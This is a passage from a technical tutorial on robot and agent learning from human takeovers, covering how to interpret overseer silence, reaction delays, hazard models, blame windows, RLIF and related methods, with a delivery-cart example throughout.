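- relaxed: 1 − Φ((0.4 − 1.5)/0.5) = 98.6%
- careful: 1 − Φ((2.5 − 1.5)/0.5) = 2.3%

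The absence of takeovers is 43 times as likely under the relaxed reward, so it multiplies the odds for that reward by 43. A learner that started with even odds now assigns about 98% probability to the overseer being relaxed about corners. If it had started with odds of 10 to 1 for "careful", it would now have odds of about 4 to 1 for "relaxed".

If the overseer had taken over, the odds would have moved the other way by a factor of 70 (97.7% divided by 1.4%). The learner learns nothing about this question from silence while the cart keeps steady, because the gap for steady is 0.4 under either reward. Most of a long log may consist of such silence. Silence is informative only during behaviour that some plausible overseer would have stopped.

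When the overseer makes several choices, Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities, assuming the choices are independent given the reward. This lets a learner combine joystick corrections, emergency stops and moments when the overseer does nothing. Jeon and colleagues also suggest treating the type of feedback as a choice in itself. If an overseer with both a joystick and a stop button presses the button, this suggests that stopping seemed better to them than anything they could steer towards.

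These inferences depend on knowing which options the overseer was choosing between. Jeon and colleagues warn that these options are usually implicit, and that a learner which gets them wrong may draw worse conclusions about the reward. For example, an overseer who never learned to use the joystick wasn't choosing to leave it alone. Their model also treats silence as approval of the robot's whole planned route, which the cart's overseer can't see. If the cart goes fast and plans to cut the corner a second later, the overseer's silence in the meantime is evidence about speed, not about cutting the corner. The takeovers that Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded suggest that overseers may not even be judging single actions.

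Silence can even count against an action, depending on how a person gives feedback. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) showed that people who train software with rewards and punishments follow different strategies. Suppose the cart's overseer had only a praise button, and pressed it after 60% of good choices and never after bad ones. Silence would then be 2.5 times as likely after a bad choice as after a good one. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* describes user studies in which some trainers used silence to convey whether an action was right, and learning sped up considerably when the algorithm interpreted that silence correctly. An overseer who can only take over is like a trainer who only punishes, so their silence usually counts as approval.

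### When the overseer may not be watching

An overseer who isn't watching has no choice to make, so their silence is no evidence about the cart. With λ as the chance of inattention, as in the earlier model of lapses,

P(silence) = λ + (1 − λ) × P(silence if watching)

The table applies this to one silent step while the cart cuts the corner.

| Chance that the overseer isn't watching | P(silence), gap 0.4 | P(silence), gap 2.5 | Odds for the smaller gap |
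|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 2.3% | 43 to 1 |
| 10% | 98.7% | 12% | 8 to 1 |
| 30% | 99.0% | 32% | 3 to 1 |
| 50% | 99.3% | 51% | 2 to 1 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 90% | 1.1 to 1 |

A small amount of inattention removes most of the evidence that an overseer's silence provides. The silence of an overseer who misses one step in ten provides less than a fifth as much evidence as that of someone who always watches. If the overseer misses a step with probability λ, a single silence can shift the learner's odds by a factor of at most 1/λ, however obvious the danger would have been to someone who was looking. The learner that had thought "careful" ten times as likely would therefore still favour it by about 5 to 1 after a silence from an overseer who watches half the time.

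Inattention alone does not weaken the evidence from a takeover. Halving the overseer's attention halves the probability of a takeover under both rewards, so a takeover still favours the reward with the larger gap by 70 to 1. The ratio falls only if some takeovers happen for no reason. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, it is 29 to 1 for an overseer who always watches and 18 to 1 for one who watches half the time.

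Repeated silences add much evidence only if the overseer's attention changes from step to step. Suppose the cart acts for ten steps (five seconds) with a gap of either 0.4 or 2.5 throughout, and the overseer never takes over. If the overseer had an independent 50% chance of watching at each step, the ten silences favour the smaller gap by about 760 to 1. If they were either watching or looking away for the whole five seconds, the odds are still just under 2 to 1. People look away for seconds at a time, so the true odds are closer to 2 to 1.

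Inattention can lead EIL to the wrong conclusion, and more data won't correct it. Suppose the overseer has the careful reward but watches only half of the corners, and so takes control 49% of the time when the cart cuts a corner. The other 51% of cut corners go into the good-enough set. If the hinge losses have a margin and cutting the corner has its own score, the best score depends only on which set is larger, so training puts the score for cutting above the floor. The overseer's corrections would still teach the cart to prefer slow and wide, but if the overseer had only a stop button, the cart would learn that cutting corners is acceptable.

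A Bayesian learner with the right λ draws the opposite conclusion from the same log. Suppose the overseer takes over at five of ten cut corners and stays silent at the other five. The silences favour the relaxed reward by a factor of about 28, but the takeovers favour the careful one by more than a billion. Even with a false-alarm rate of 2%, the careful reward is still favoured by about 80,000 to 1. If there were no false alarms, two takeovers in ten would be enough to favour the careful reward, but one would not.

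This depends on having a good estimate of λ. Assuming full attention gives odds of 43 to 1 from a silent step that should give only 2 to 1, while assuming too little attention understates the evidence. Using a camera to record where the overseer is looking would work better than using any average rate. Suppose the overseer watches during one of two silent steps. If the learner has only the average rate of one half, the two steps together give odds of about 4 to 1. If it has a record of which step the overseer watched, they give 43 to 1, all of it from that step.

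## Correcting for the overseer's reaction delay

Even an overseer who watches every step takes over late. The examples so far ignored this delay and logged each takeover with the action that prompted it. Real logs pair a takeover with whatever the agent was doing when the overseer took control, which the overseer may not have objected to.

Suppose the cart goes fast at step 16, cuts the corner at steps 17 and 18, and keeps steady again at steps 19 and 20. The overseer decides to step in when they see it cut the corner, but they don't move the joystick until step 20. Going by the timing alone, they seem to have let the cart cut the corner twice and then taken over because it was keeping steady.

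This would badly mislead a learner that is inferring whether the overseer is careful or relaxed about corners. Each silence during a cut favours the relaxed reward by 43 to 1, so the two together favour it by about 1,900 to 1. The takeover does not offset this, because keeping steady has a gap of 0.4 under both rewards.

Delay also hurts learners that ignore timing. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, trained HG-DAgger, which copies only the corrections, on a simulated humanoid with a trained policy as the overseer. With the amount of expert data held fixed, the learner's average reward was 4,165 when the overseer's delays were short, 3,714 when they were medium and 3,343 when they were long. They think delay worsens a known weakness of corrections, which is that they teach recovery better than prevention. Correcting the timing in the log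 can't supply the early corrections that a late overseer never gave. Pronovost and colleagues found that a fixed simulated delay also harmed a learner trained only to avoid emergency stops, though a method that kept the agent near its original policy was robust to the delay.

### Noticing, deciding and moving

An overseer has to notice the behaviour, decide to step in, and move. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides this process into five stages for drivers, who perceive a signal, process it, choose a response, get their hands and feet back to the wheel and pedals, and steer or brake. The cart's overseer already has the joystick in hand, so they can skip most of the fourth stage.

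By the time the overseer starts moving to take control, they have already decided, so nothing the agent does during the movement contributed to the decision. The time spent deciding is harder to classify because some of it may be deliberate waiting. While collecting data from human experts, Zhu and colleagues found that the experts sometimes failed to react in time. At other times, an expert could see the car slowly making a mistake and might have been waiting to see if it would recover. Such waiting is evidence of what the overseer tolerates, and a correction that treats it as reaction time discards that evidence. An evidence accumulation model already includes some of the deciding time, so subtracting the whole delay as well would put the decision too early.

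### How long people take

Most measurements of reaction delay come from automated driving. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, mostly in driving simulators, in which drivers had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. They timed each takeover from a request to take over, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Mean takeover times across 520 experimental conditions averaged 2.72 seconds, or between five and six of the cart's half-second steps, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers in the slowest condition had been given a 60-second countdown.

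The most informative comparisons changed one condition within the same study.

| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the driver had to act | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present* | +0.49 s |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything | +0.29 s |
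| Able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Some request to take over instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of sight alone* | −1.41 s |

\* Based on five or fewer studies.

Age had no consistent effect. The effect of available time suggests that drivers with time to spare use some of it. A later systematic review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang et al., 2025), also associates longer time budgets with slower but better takeovers. Takeover time is therefore partly a choice, and Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so.

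The cart overseer's situation is closer to the conditions where the driver was supposed to keep monitoring the road. The mean there was 2.14 seconds, compared with 2.80 seconds where the car did the monitoring. A person who is already watching with a joystick in hand should be faster still. The examples below assume a delay of 2, 3 or 4 steps (1 to 2 seconds), with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

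The average also doesn't show how slowly some drivers respond, as Martens and Zhang (2020) caution in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, which presents the same meta-analysis. Response times are skewed, with a long tail of slow ones. In the 14 studies that reported both figures, the mean was 1.123 times the median. If individual times follow a log-normal distribution (their logarithms are normally distributed), that ratio and a mean of 2.72 seconds imply that one driver in 20 takes less than 1.1 seconds and one in 20 takes more than 5.3 seconds. Conditions with slower average takeovers also had more variable takeover times, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation.

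### Shifting the log by a fixed lag

*Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning* (Bi, Dhiman and colleagues, 2020) includes the delay in a threshold rule. The expert takes over at step t if the probability of catastrophic damage they perceived from the state and action k* steps earlier was above a threshold, where k* is an unknown constant.

If k* were known, the correction would be simple. With a lag of 3, the modeller would move the cart's takeover from step 20 to step 17, when the overseer decided to act. The modeller should also drop steps 18 to 20 from the evidence, because the overseer's inaction after deciding wasn't approval.

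Correcting every takeover by the same lag fails when delays vary and the bad behaviour is brief. If the overseer always decides at step 17, the log records the takeover at step 19, 20 or 21. Moving each one back three steps puts a fifth of them at step 16, when the cart was only going fast. The average delay from the driving studies would be worse, since five or six steps back from step 20 is before the cart did anything wrong. The exact lag matters less when trouble develops slowly. Spencer and colleagues gave their expert's reaction time little weight because their toy car's plans typically led it into a bad state over a much longer stretch.

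### Spreading credit over earlier steps

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, an algorithm that learns from a person who rewards or criticises an agent as it acts. TAMER faces the same timing problem. The agent may take several actions before the person responds to one of them, so TAMER divides the response among them.

*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) explains the rule. TAMER starts with a probability density f over possible delays. The credit for an earlier step is the probability that the person was responding to that step, so a step that lasted from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds before the feedback receives

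credit = ∫ f(x) dx, for delays x from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds

The shape of f strongly affects the result. A narrow density concentrates the credit on one or two steps, while a wide one also penalises harmless steps nearby.

Suppose the cart's overseer had a criticism button worth −1 and pressed it at step 20. With the cart's delay probabilities, step 16 would receive a credit of −0.3, step 17 would receive −0.5 and step 18 would receive −0.2. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) describes a step's training label as the sum of its credits from all the feedback. A second press at step 21 would add −0.3 to step 17, −0.5 to step 18 and −0.2 to step 19. Step 17 would have a label of −0.8, and TAMER would train its model of the overseer's feedback to predict that label.

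*Deep TAMER* (2017), a version for agents that learn from complex inputs, instead compares its prediction for each step with the feedback itself and weights the error by the credit. After the first press, step 16 would have a target of −1 with a weight of 0.3, rather than a target of −0.3. The weight determines how strongly training pulls the prediction towards −1, but without opposing feedback on going fast, the prediction would still eventually reach −1. Deep TAMER also stores feedback and trains on it repeatedly, because people give little of it.

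Takeovers can be divided among earlier steps in the same way, but each step's credit depends only on the delay. Step 16 therefore gets more credit than step 18, even though going fast at step 16 has a much smaller gap than cutting the corner at step 18.

### Treating the decision as hidden

A hazard model combines the delay with what the overseer was likely to object to. The name comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long it takes for something to happen. The hazard h(t) is the probability that the overseer decides to take over at step t, given that they haven't decided already. Under the noisy threshold rule,

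h(t) = Φ((g(t) − B)/σ)

where g(t) is the gap at step t. The log doesn't show the decision itself, only the takeover that follows after the delay. For a takeover at step 20, the probability that the decision came at step t is proportional to

f(20 − t) × h(t) × (probability of no decision before step t)

where f now gives the probability of each delay in steps. With B = 1.5 and σ = 0.5, the hazard is 0.159 for going fast and 0.977 for cutting the corner. Possible delays run from 2 to 4 steps, so the decision must have come at step 16, 17 or 18. Any earlier silence multiplies all three products by the same amount and cancels out.

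| Step | Gap | Delay probability | No decision yet | Hazard | Product | Probability of decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.159 | 0.048 | 10% |
| 17 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.841 | 0.977 | 0.411 | 89% |
| 18 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.019 | 0.977 | 0.004 | 1% |

Based on the delay alone, step 18 had a probability of 20%. The hazard model reduces it to 1%, because an overseer who was going to object to the cut would almost certainly have done so at step 17. This assumes the overseer was paying attention. If they had an independent 30% chance of looking away at each step, step 18 would rise to 10% and step 17 would fall to 81%.

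The model also changes how to interpret steps without a takeover. Step 16 now counts as 90% no takeover and 10% takeover. At step 18, there was a 99% probability that the overseer had already decided to take over, so the lack of a takeover there is almost no evidence of approval. Steps 19 and 20 provide no evidence at all.

To compare rewards, the learner adds up the products. The sum is 0.462 under the careful reward and 0.056 under the relaxed reward, where cutting the corner has a hazard of only 0.014. The log therefore favours the careful reward by about 8 to 1, whereas the literal reading favoured the relaxed one by 1,900 to 1.

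The learner should calculate the total for each possible reward, rather than settle on one reward first and use it to locate the decision. If it assumed the overseer was relaxed about corners, it would put the decision at step 16 with 85% probability and might conclude that the overseer disliked speed. Further training on that conclusion could reinforce the error. Calculating every total takes a lot of computation when there are many possible rewards.

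Because of the delay, the absence of a takeover is also weaker evidence near the end of a log. If the cart cuts the corner for one step and the drive ends on the next, the overseer had no time to respond. If the drive ends three steps after the cut, the log would show a takeover delayed by two or three steps but not one delayed by four. The absence of a takeover then favours the relaxed reward by about 3 to 1 instead of 43 to 1.

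### Learning where to end up

Bi and colleagues use a training target meant to depend less on the delay. Their top-level policy predicts a sub-goal, meaning where the car should be k steps ahead, and their bottom-level policy chooses the steering and braking to get there. When an expert takes over late, the car's actions just before the takeover are bad examples, but the expert soon brings the car back to roughly where it should have been. If k is large enough, the state the car reaches k steps later is therefore a reasonable sub-goal even for the steps before the takeover.

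To train the top level, they convert camera images into lists of numbers. The predicted sub-goal has to be close to the numbers for the image the car saw k steps later and far from those for a randomly chosen image. Without the random image, the network could succeed by giving the same answer everywhere.

They add backtracking, which rewrites the actions recorded just before a takeover. It assumes the car was still driving well M steps earlier and interpolates between its action then and the expert's first action. If the car was steering straight four steps before the takeover and the expert steered left by 0.4, linear interpolation would relabel the three steps in between as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to the left. If M is too small, the interpolation starts from an action that was already bad.

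In a driving simulator, both sub-goals and backtracking increased how long and how far the car drove between takeovers, and combining them worked best. Bi and colleagues recorded four frames a second and tried values of k from 1 to 15 frames, of which 5 frames, or 1.25 seconds, worked best. With k = 1, the car learned only to react, and with large values the bottom-level policy couldn't learn to reach goals so far away.

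The best k depends on both the expert's delay and how well the lower policy can follow a goal, so it can't be taken as an estimate of the delay. Some of the improvement also comes from sub-goals making the car plan further ahead, rather than from correcting the delay. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation is heuristic. It also discards most of the driving without takeovers, and with it the information in the overseer's decisions not to intervene.

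### Asking the overseer how late they were

Zhu and colleagues get information about the delay from the person. In their model, the overseer adds up the costs of the agent's actions over a window of recent steps and takes over when the total exceeds a threshold. They use an action's cost in place of its gap, and they give a distracted overseer a higher threshold.

After a takeover, or later when reviewing the data, the overseer rates how far things had gone:

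- 1: a minor mistake, such as a small deviation.
- 2: a significant mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within ten steps.
- 3: a critical state that would end the run without immediate action.
- 4: a crash, or a takeover that came too late to prevent one.

The learner then compares stretches of driving. A stretch that led to a takeover under a threshold of 3 should have a higher total cost than one without a takeover under a threshold of 3 or less. It can't be compared with a stretch without a takeover under a threshold of 4, because the overseer would have let more go wrong before taking over. These comparisons constrain the total costs but don't show which step caused the takeover. A second loss assigns a cost to artificially disturbed expert actions, and the method failed without this loss.

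On a simulated highway with more than 2,200 takeovers by human experts, the resulting car crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger and 100% for Spencer and colleagues' method. Part of this advantage came from extra unsupervised drives that ended in failure. Without them, the failure rate was 50%. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the experts' ratings with the threshold they had asked the experts to aim for, the rate was 58%. At a simulated intersection, the methods differed much less, with failure rates of 40% to 45%.

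Raising the threshold to represent distraction confuses inattention with tolerance. An overseer who looked away for two seconds and one who watched and didn't mind may both receive a rating of 3, but only the second accepted what happened.

### Taking over before anything has gone wrong

Some takeovers come before the behaviour the overseer wants to prevent. Suppose an overseer has watched a cart cut corners all morning and takes over at step 20, while it is still steady on the approach. The cut they were worried about would have come at step 22. The lag from the cut to the takeover is therefore −2 steps, even though the overseer still needed a few steps to move after deciding.

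Changing the delay can't account for this, because the overseer was reacting to an action the cart never took. The modeller has to replace the gap for what the cart did with the gap for what the overseer expected it to do, as in Korkmaz and Bıyık's rule. This overseer puts the chance of a cut corner at 70%, which gives a 77% probability that they decide to take over, compared with 1.4% if the gap is based on the cart's actual action.

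The log doesn't record what the overseer expected, but a modeller can start by running the cart's policy forward from the state at the takeover to see how often it would have cut the corner. Location also helps, because anticipatory takeovers should cluster before blind corners, while accidental ones should occur anywhere.

Driving researchers have run into the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues left out 16 reports in which drivers received more than one signal at different moments, because nobody could tell which signal the drivers had responded to. In one example, the obstacle was visible three seconds before the request, so a driver could take over before being asked. Ordinary takeover logs rarely contain a request, and any visible change in the scene could be the signal.

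### Estimating the delay

An engineer can measure the delay directly by making the agent do something unmistakably bad at a known moment, in a safe place, and timing the overseer's response. This will probably underestimate the usual delay. In the driving studies, the second takeover was a second faster than the first, and drivers who could anticipate a request were also faster. Delays may later grow as the agent improves, because overseers who trust it pay less attention. Zhu and colleagues built this into their experiments by raising the target threshold as training went on.

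The hazard model can also estimate the distribution of delays from an ordinary log. The modeller starts with a guess, such as 20% for a delay of two steps, 50% for three and 30% for four, and uses it to calculate the probability of each delay for every takeover. For the takeover at step 20, these probabilities are 1%, 89% and 10%. If the probabilities for all 40 takeovers add up to 6, 26 and 8, the new estimate is 15%, 65% and 20%. The modeller repeats the calculation until the estimates stop changing. This is an example of the expectation-maximisation algorithm, and the same loop can update the values and the tolerance.

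Only takeovers after a sudden change in the agent's behaviour are informative about the delay. If the cart had gone fast at all three steps, the probabilities for delays of two, three and four steps would have been 16%, 49% and 35%, close to the modeller's starting values of 20%, 50% and 30%.

When behaviour worsens gradually, a long delay looks like a high tolerance. Suppose the cart drifts towards the kerb and the gap grows by 0.25 at every step. A takeover logged at a gap of 2.25 fits an overseer with B = 1.5 and a delay of three steps, and it equally fits one with B = 2.25 and no delay. Different rates of drift separate the two, because without noise

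gap at the logged takeover = B + rate × delay

If the cart drifts twice as fast, the first overseer's takeover appears at a gap of 3.0 and the second's still appears at 2.25. In a plot of the gap at takeover against the drift rate, the intercept is therefore the tolerance and the slope is the delay. An overseer who accumulates evidence also takes over at larger gaps when the drift is faster, but the curve flattens as the rate increases, so distinguishing this overseer from one with a reaction delay requires at least three drift rates.

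Any of these estimates can easily miss long delays. If the cart crashes or corrects itself while the overseer is still reaching for the joystick, the log may contain no takeover, so the slowest responses are left out of the data.

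## Assigning blame to the actions before a takeover

Correcting for delay recovers the step at which the overseer decided to take over, but the mistake that led to the decision may have happened much earlier. Suppose the cart turns into a dead-end alley at step 10. The alley is too narrow to turn round in, and the cart's software doesn't let it reverse. The cart drives steadily until it stops in front of a wall at step 30. The overseer, who didn't know about the wall, decides at that moment to take over and backs the cart out with the joystick. The mistake was the turn, 20 steps or ten seconds before the decision.

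An overseer who applied the gap rule and knew the neighbourhood would have taken over at step 10, because turning in is much worse than driving past. It is harder to tell which action to blame when the overseer learns something late, or judges the state or recent progress instead of a single action.

*Of Errors and Echoes* (2026), a study of language-model agents that use software tools, sorts bad steps into new errors, missed corrections and inherited consequences, using only what the agent could have seen at the time. If a sign at the entrance read "no through road", the cart's turn was a new error. If the alley had a wider spot from which the wall was visible, driving past it was a missed correction. The last few steps were only inherited consequences. With no sign and no wider spot, the cart made no error on the evidence it had, although a learner can still discover that the turn leads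 to a takeover.

### Marking a fixed number of steps

The simplest approach is a blame window, which marks a stretch of the agent's actions before each takeover as bad. EIL puts these steps in its bad set. Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps before each takeover of their toy car, or about three metres of driving. They chose this length because the car planned 15 steps ahead, so by the time it reached a bad state it had usually been heading there for about that long. EIL can also mark the start of the expert's recovery as bad, since the expert takes over in a bad state, but Spencer and colleagues left this out because their expert was skilled.

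In the alley, a 15-step window covers steps 16 to 30. It marks the stop at the wall as bad, along with 14 steps of harmless steady driving, and leaves the turn in the good-enough set. More training won't move the blame back to the turn, because EIL's score doesn't have to include later consequences, so low scores inside the alley don't affect the score for entering it.

Harmless steps are a problem wherever the agent goes wrong only some of the time. Suppose the cart approaches the blind corner steadily in ten drives and cuts the corner in eight of them, and the overseer takes over each time it does. The steady approach goes into the bad set eight times and the good-enough set twice. As with the inattentive overseer, hinge losses with a margin favour the larger set, so the approach scores below the floor. If the cart later stopped cutting the corner, seven drives without a takeover would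 bring the score back above the floor. But the cart may now avoid the steady approach and so never make those drives.

Spencer and colleagues report that a badly chosen window makes performance decline gradually towards that of HG-DAgger, which uses no window at all.

### Giving the steps no weight

A method can also ignore the steps before a takeover instead of marking them as bad. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, describe Sirius, a system in which a robot arm works under supervision and learns from the recordings. Sirius uses weighted behavioural cloning, which copies recorded actions but gives some of them more influence than others. It sorts the recordings into demonstrations, corrective actions, ordinary robot steps and "pre-intervention" steps, and the weight of each class is

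weight = share the class should have in training / share it has in the log

Corrective actions get half of the total training weight, demonstrations keep their share, pre-intervention steps get none, and ordinary robot steps get the rest. If a log contains 20% demonstrations, 10% corrective actions, 10% pre-intervention steps and 60% ordinary steps, the weights per step are 1, 5, 0 and 0.5, respectively.

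The pre-intervention class also covers 15 steps, but here the window mainly corrects for the operator's reaction time of about two seconds, or roughly 15 of the arm's actions.

Giving a step no weight is a milder error than marking it as bad. In the alley, Sirius would lose 14 examples of ordinary steady driving, which the cart has plenty of. But the turn is outside the window, so Sirius would copy it at a weight of 0.5. For this method, a window that is too short does more harm than one that is somewhat too long.

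Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues tested the pre-intervention class by treating its steps as ordinary robot steps, and performance fell on the simulated tasks. Over three rounds, the full method had success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than the best earlier methods. One operator supervised each task, so the right pre-intervention window may differ for other people.

They also trained a value-learning method on the same recordings, with a reward of 1 for success, 0.25 for corrective steps and −0.25 for pre-intervention steps. It did worse, and they suspect this is because the recordings contained only successes, since the human rescued every run.

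### Who earned the success

Runs in which the overseer takes over cause problems for any method that learns from outcomes. Suppose the overseer backs the cart out of the alley and returns control, and the cart then delivers its parcel. A method that credits every step for the delivery also rewards the cart's turn into the alley, and if the delivery fails, it penalizes the overseer's corrections along with the cart's mistakes.

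Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, assign blame by who was in control rather than by counting steps. They label each run a success or a failure and apply that label only to the steps the robot takes after the last takeover. Their method imitates the corrective actions but doesn't label them, and it doesn't label the steps before a takeover either.

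Their two-armed robot packed a pencil pouch, a paper bag and a snack bag. From the end of ordinary fine-tuning to the best point in further training, its success rate rose from 36% to 92% on the pencil pouch, from 44% to 88% on the paper bag and from 12% to 38% on the snack bag. The comparison that comes closest to testing the labelling rule also changed how the method weighted each step, so the rule's own contribution is unknown.

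The rule avoids false credit, but it doesn't show where the mistake happened. Fang and colleagues train a network to estimate the chance of success from each state, and that estimate should drop when the cart enters the alley. But if the overseer always rescues the cart and returns control on the street, no labelled step comes from the alley, so the network has no data from which to learn that the alley is bad.

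Language agents have a similar problem. In a pilot study for *ProAS* (2026), unreasonable actions made up about 40% of successful runs in two text-based environments, and training reinforced them because it credited every step equally. Steps that made no progress were concentrated in failed runs, where earlier steps often made the late ones unavoidable. *ProAS* therefore recommends suppressing the actions that push later steps furthest off course.

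### Carrying a penalty back through the values

Luo and colleagues avoid choosing a window. RLIF gives a reward of −1 to the agent's last step before a takeover and 0 to every other step, and uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that collects as little penalty as possible. For each recorded step, the learner moves its estimated value towards

reward + γ × (estimated value of the action its policy would take next)

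With γ = 0.9, the stop at the wall has a value of −1 if no other takeover follows. The step before it has a value of 0.9 × −1 = −0.90, the one before that −0.81, and so on back to the entrance.

| Steps before the penalised one | Cart's action | Value, γ = 0.9 | Value, γ = 0.99 | 15-step window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stop at the wall | −1.00 | −1.00 | bad |
| 1 | steady in the alley | −0.90 | −0.99 | bad |
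| 5 | steady in the alley | −0.59 | −0.95 | bad |
| 10 | steady in the alley | −0.35 | −0.90 | bad |
| 20 | turn into the alley | −0.12 | −0.82 | good enough |

The turn into the alley has the smallest penalty in the table, but the cart still learns to avoid it because it compares actions available in the same state. At the entrance, turning in is worth −0.12 and driving past is worth 0. Five steps from the wall, keeping steady is worth −0.59, but the cart's other options also end in a takeover, so it learns that its position is bad rather than that steady driving is bad. Once in the alley, the cart also learns an odd preference for going slowly, because reaching the wall one step later is worth −0.53.

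With value learning, the blame also changes as the agent improves. While the cart cuts the blind corner 80% of the time, the last steady step of the approach has a value of 0.9 × 0.8 × −1 = −0.72. Once the cart goes slow and wide, the same recorded step has a value of 0, without anyone relabelling the log. Under EIL, the eight bad labels would remain.

The difficulty is that with γ = 0.9, the learner has to detect a difference of 0.12 between two estimates that a neural network produces from limited data. With the discount of 0.99 that Luo and colleagues used, the difference is 0.82. Their real-robot runs lasted at most 50 steps, so a mistake on the first step would still carry a penalty of 0.61 if the takeover came on the last. A higher discount also adds noise, because each action's value then includes penalties for needless takeovers further in the future.

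#### What the guarantee covers

Using J again for the average total discounted reward of a whole run, the theorem amounts to

J(learner) ≥ max(J(expert), J(reference)) − δε/(1 − γ)

The expert is the policy that makes the corrections, the reference is the policy whose values determine when to step in, and δ is the tolerance. ε is the rate at which the learner's action differs from the expert's or the reference's, whichever is higher. If δ = 1.5, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the learner can fall short of the better of the two policies by at most 3.0.

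The proof first shows that if the overseer is right more than half the time, the best policy for the takeover signal never exceeds the tolerance, because staying within it always reduces the chance of a takeover. Each differing action therefore loses at most δ, and with discounting these losses add up to at most δε/(1 − γ). The equivalent bound for DAgger has only J(expert) where this one has the maximum, so in the worst case, though not necessarily in typical results, a clumsy expert with good judgment limits DAgger more than RLIF.

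The theorem assumes that the learner has already found the best policy for the signal, and that this overseer would tolerate both the expert and the reference policy. It also assumes that the overseer judges each action as it happens. Apart from random errors, the penalised step is then the bad one, so there is no earlier mistake to find. The theorem does not cover an overseer who takes over only once the learner has reached a dead end.

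#### RLIF in simulation and on robots

In simulation, RLIF's advantage was largest when the expert was weak. The table shows results with the weakest expert for each task. Scores for the pen task are the percentage of successful runs, and scores for the other two are percentages of a reference expert's score.

| Task | Expert's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF, value-based takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers |
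|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand turning a pen | about 10 | 29 | 64 | 28 |
| Two-legged walker | about 20 | 12 | 103 | 19 |
| One-legged hopper | about 15 | 25 | 108 | 75 |

With random takeovers, the −1 penalty fell on arbitrary steps, and most of the advantage disappeared for the pen and the walker. The hopper still did fairly well. Its learner started from 50 zero-penalty runs by a strong expert and probably learned a good deal by staying close to them.

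Luo and colleagues also had an operator supervise a real arm. Whenever the operator touched a 3D mouse, the previous step received the −1. In six rounds, or about 20 minutes, the arm learned to fit a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and it succeeded in all 20 test trials. It learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds and succeeded 95% of the time.

Teegavarapu and colleagues had less success with RLIF. Four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, and RLIF learned neither task within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps available. RLIF penalises only one step per takeover, so it may need more data for the penalty to reach the earlier mistakes.

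### Extending a takeover forwards

A takeover is also evidence about states the agent never reached. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, predict where the agent would go if it repeated its current action for ten steps, and show this path to the overseer. If the overseer takes over, the method assumes that they would prefer their own action to the agent's in the first L predicted states too. Each of these states adds

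loss = ln(1 + (π(agent's action)/π(overseer's action))^β)

where π is the probability that the policy gives each action in that state and β is 0.1. When the agent's action is ten times as probable as the overseer's, the loss is 0.81, and it falls to 0.69 when they are equally probable. A second loss trains the policy to copy the corrective actions.

At the cart's corner, the overseer's preference for going slow and wide over cutting the corner would also apply to states in which the cart is partway through the cut. That is reasonable at first, but four steps later the cart may be beside the wall, where the overseer would brake rather than go slow and wide, and the assumed preference would be wrong.

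Cai and colleagues prove a bound that contains this trade-off. The difference in total reward between the human and the learned policy grows at most in proportion to

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

Here ε is the remaining training error, δ_pref measures how much the assumed preferences differ from what the human would prefer, and δ_dist measures how much the states in the preference data differ from those the agent visits. A larger L reduces δ_dist and increases δ_pref. In a driving simulator, the success rate rose as L went from 2 to 4 and eventually fell as L increased further.

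After a real person supervised 10,000 steps of simulated driving, the resulting agent succeeded in 76% of test runs, compared with 46% for the best earlier method. EIL succeeded in 1%, even though the person drove for 69% of its training. That isn't a fair test of blame windows in general, because this agent had to learn continuous steering and acceleration from 259 inputs, while Spencer and colleagues' car had to learn only five weights. Preferences alone weren't enough. In a test with a simulated expert, removing the loss for copying corrections cut the success rate from 81% to 4%.

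None of this would teach the cart to avoid the alley, because the predicted path covers only one second and the wall is ten seconds from the entrance. Showing the overseer the path can still make blame easier to assign, since an overseer who sees a collision coming takes over sooner after the mistake.

### Rewarding the correction but not the failure

Q-OIL, the learning method of Teegavarapu and colleagues, adds a bonus b to the reward for every corrective step, which encourages the robot to explore what the person did. It doesn't treat the corrections as the right answer, because they are often poor. The robot also receives an ordinary task reward, such as 1 for success.

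The obvious version of this idea also passes some of the bonus back to the failure that caused the takeover. Suppose the cart cuts the corner, the overseer takes over for three steps, b = 0.5, and the cart has learned to copy those steps in the same states. Ignoring the task reward, the first corrective step is worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 = 1.355. Cutting the corner leads to that step, so it is worth 0.9 × 1.355, or about 1.22. Going slow and wide without help earns no bonus, so the cart would learn to cut the corner.

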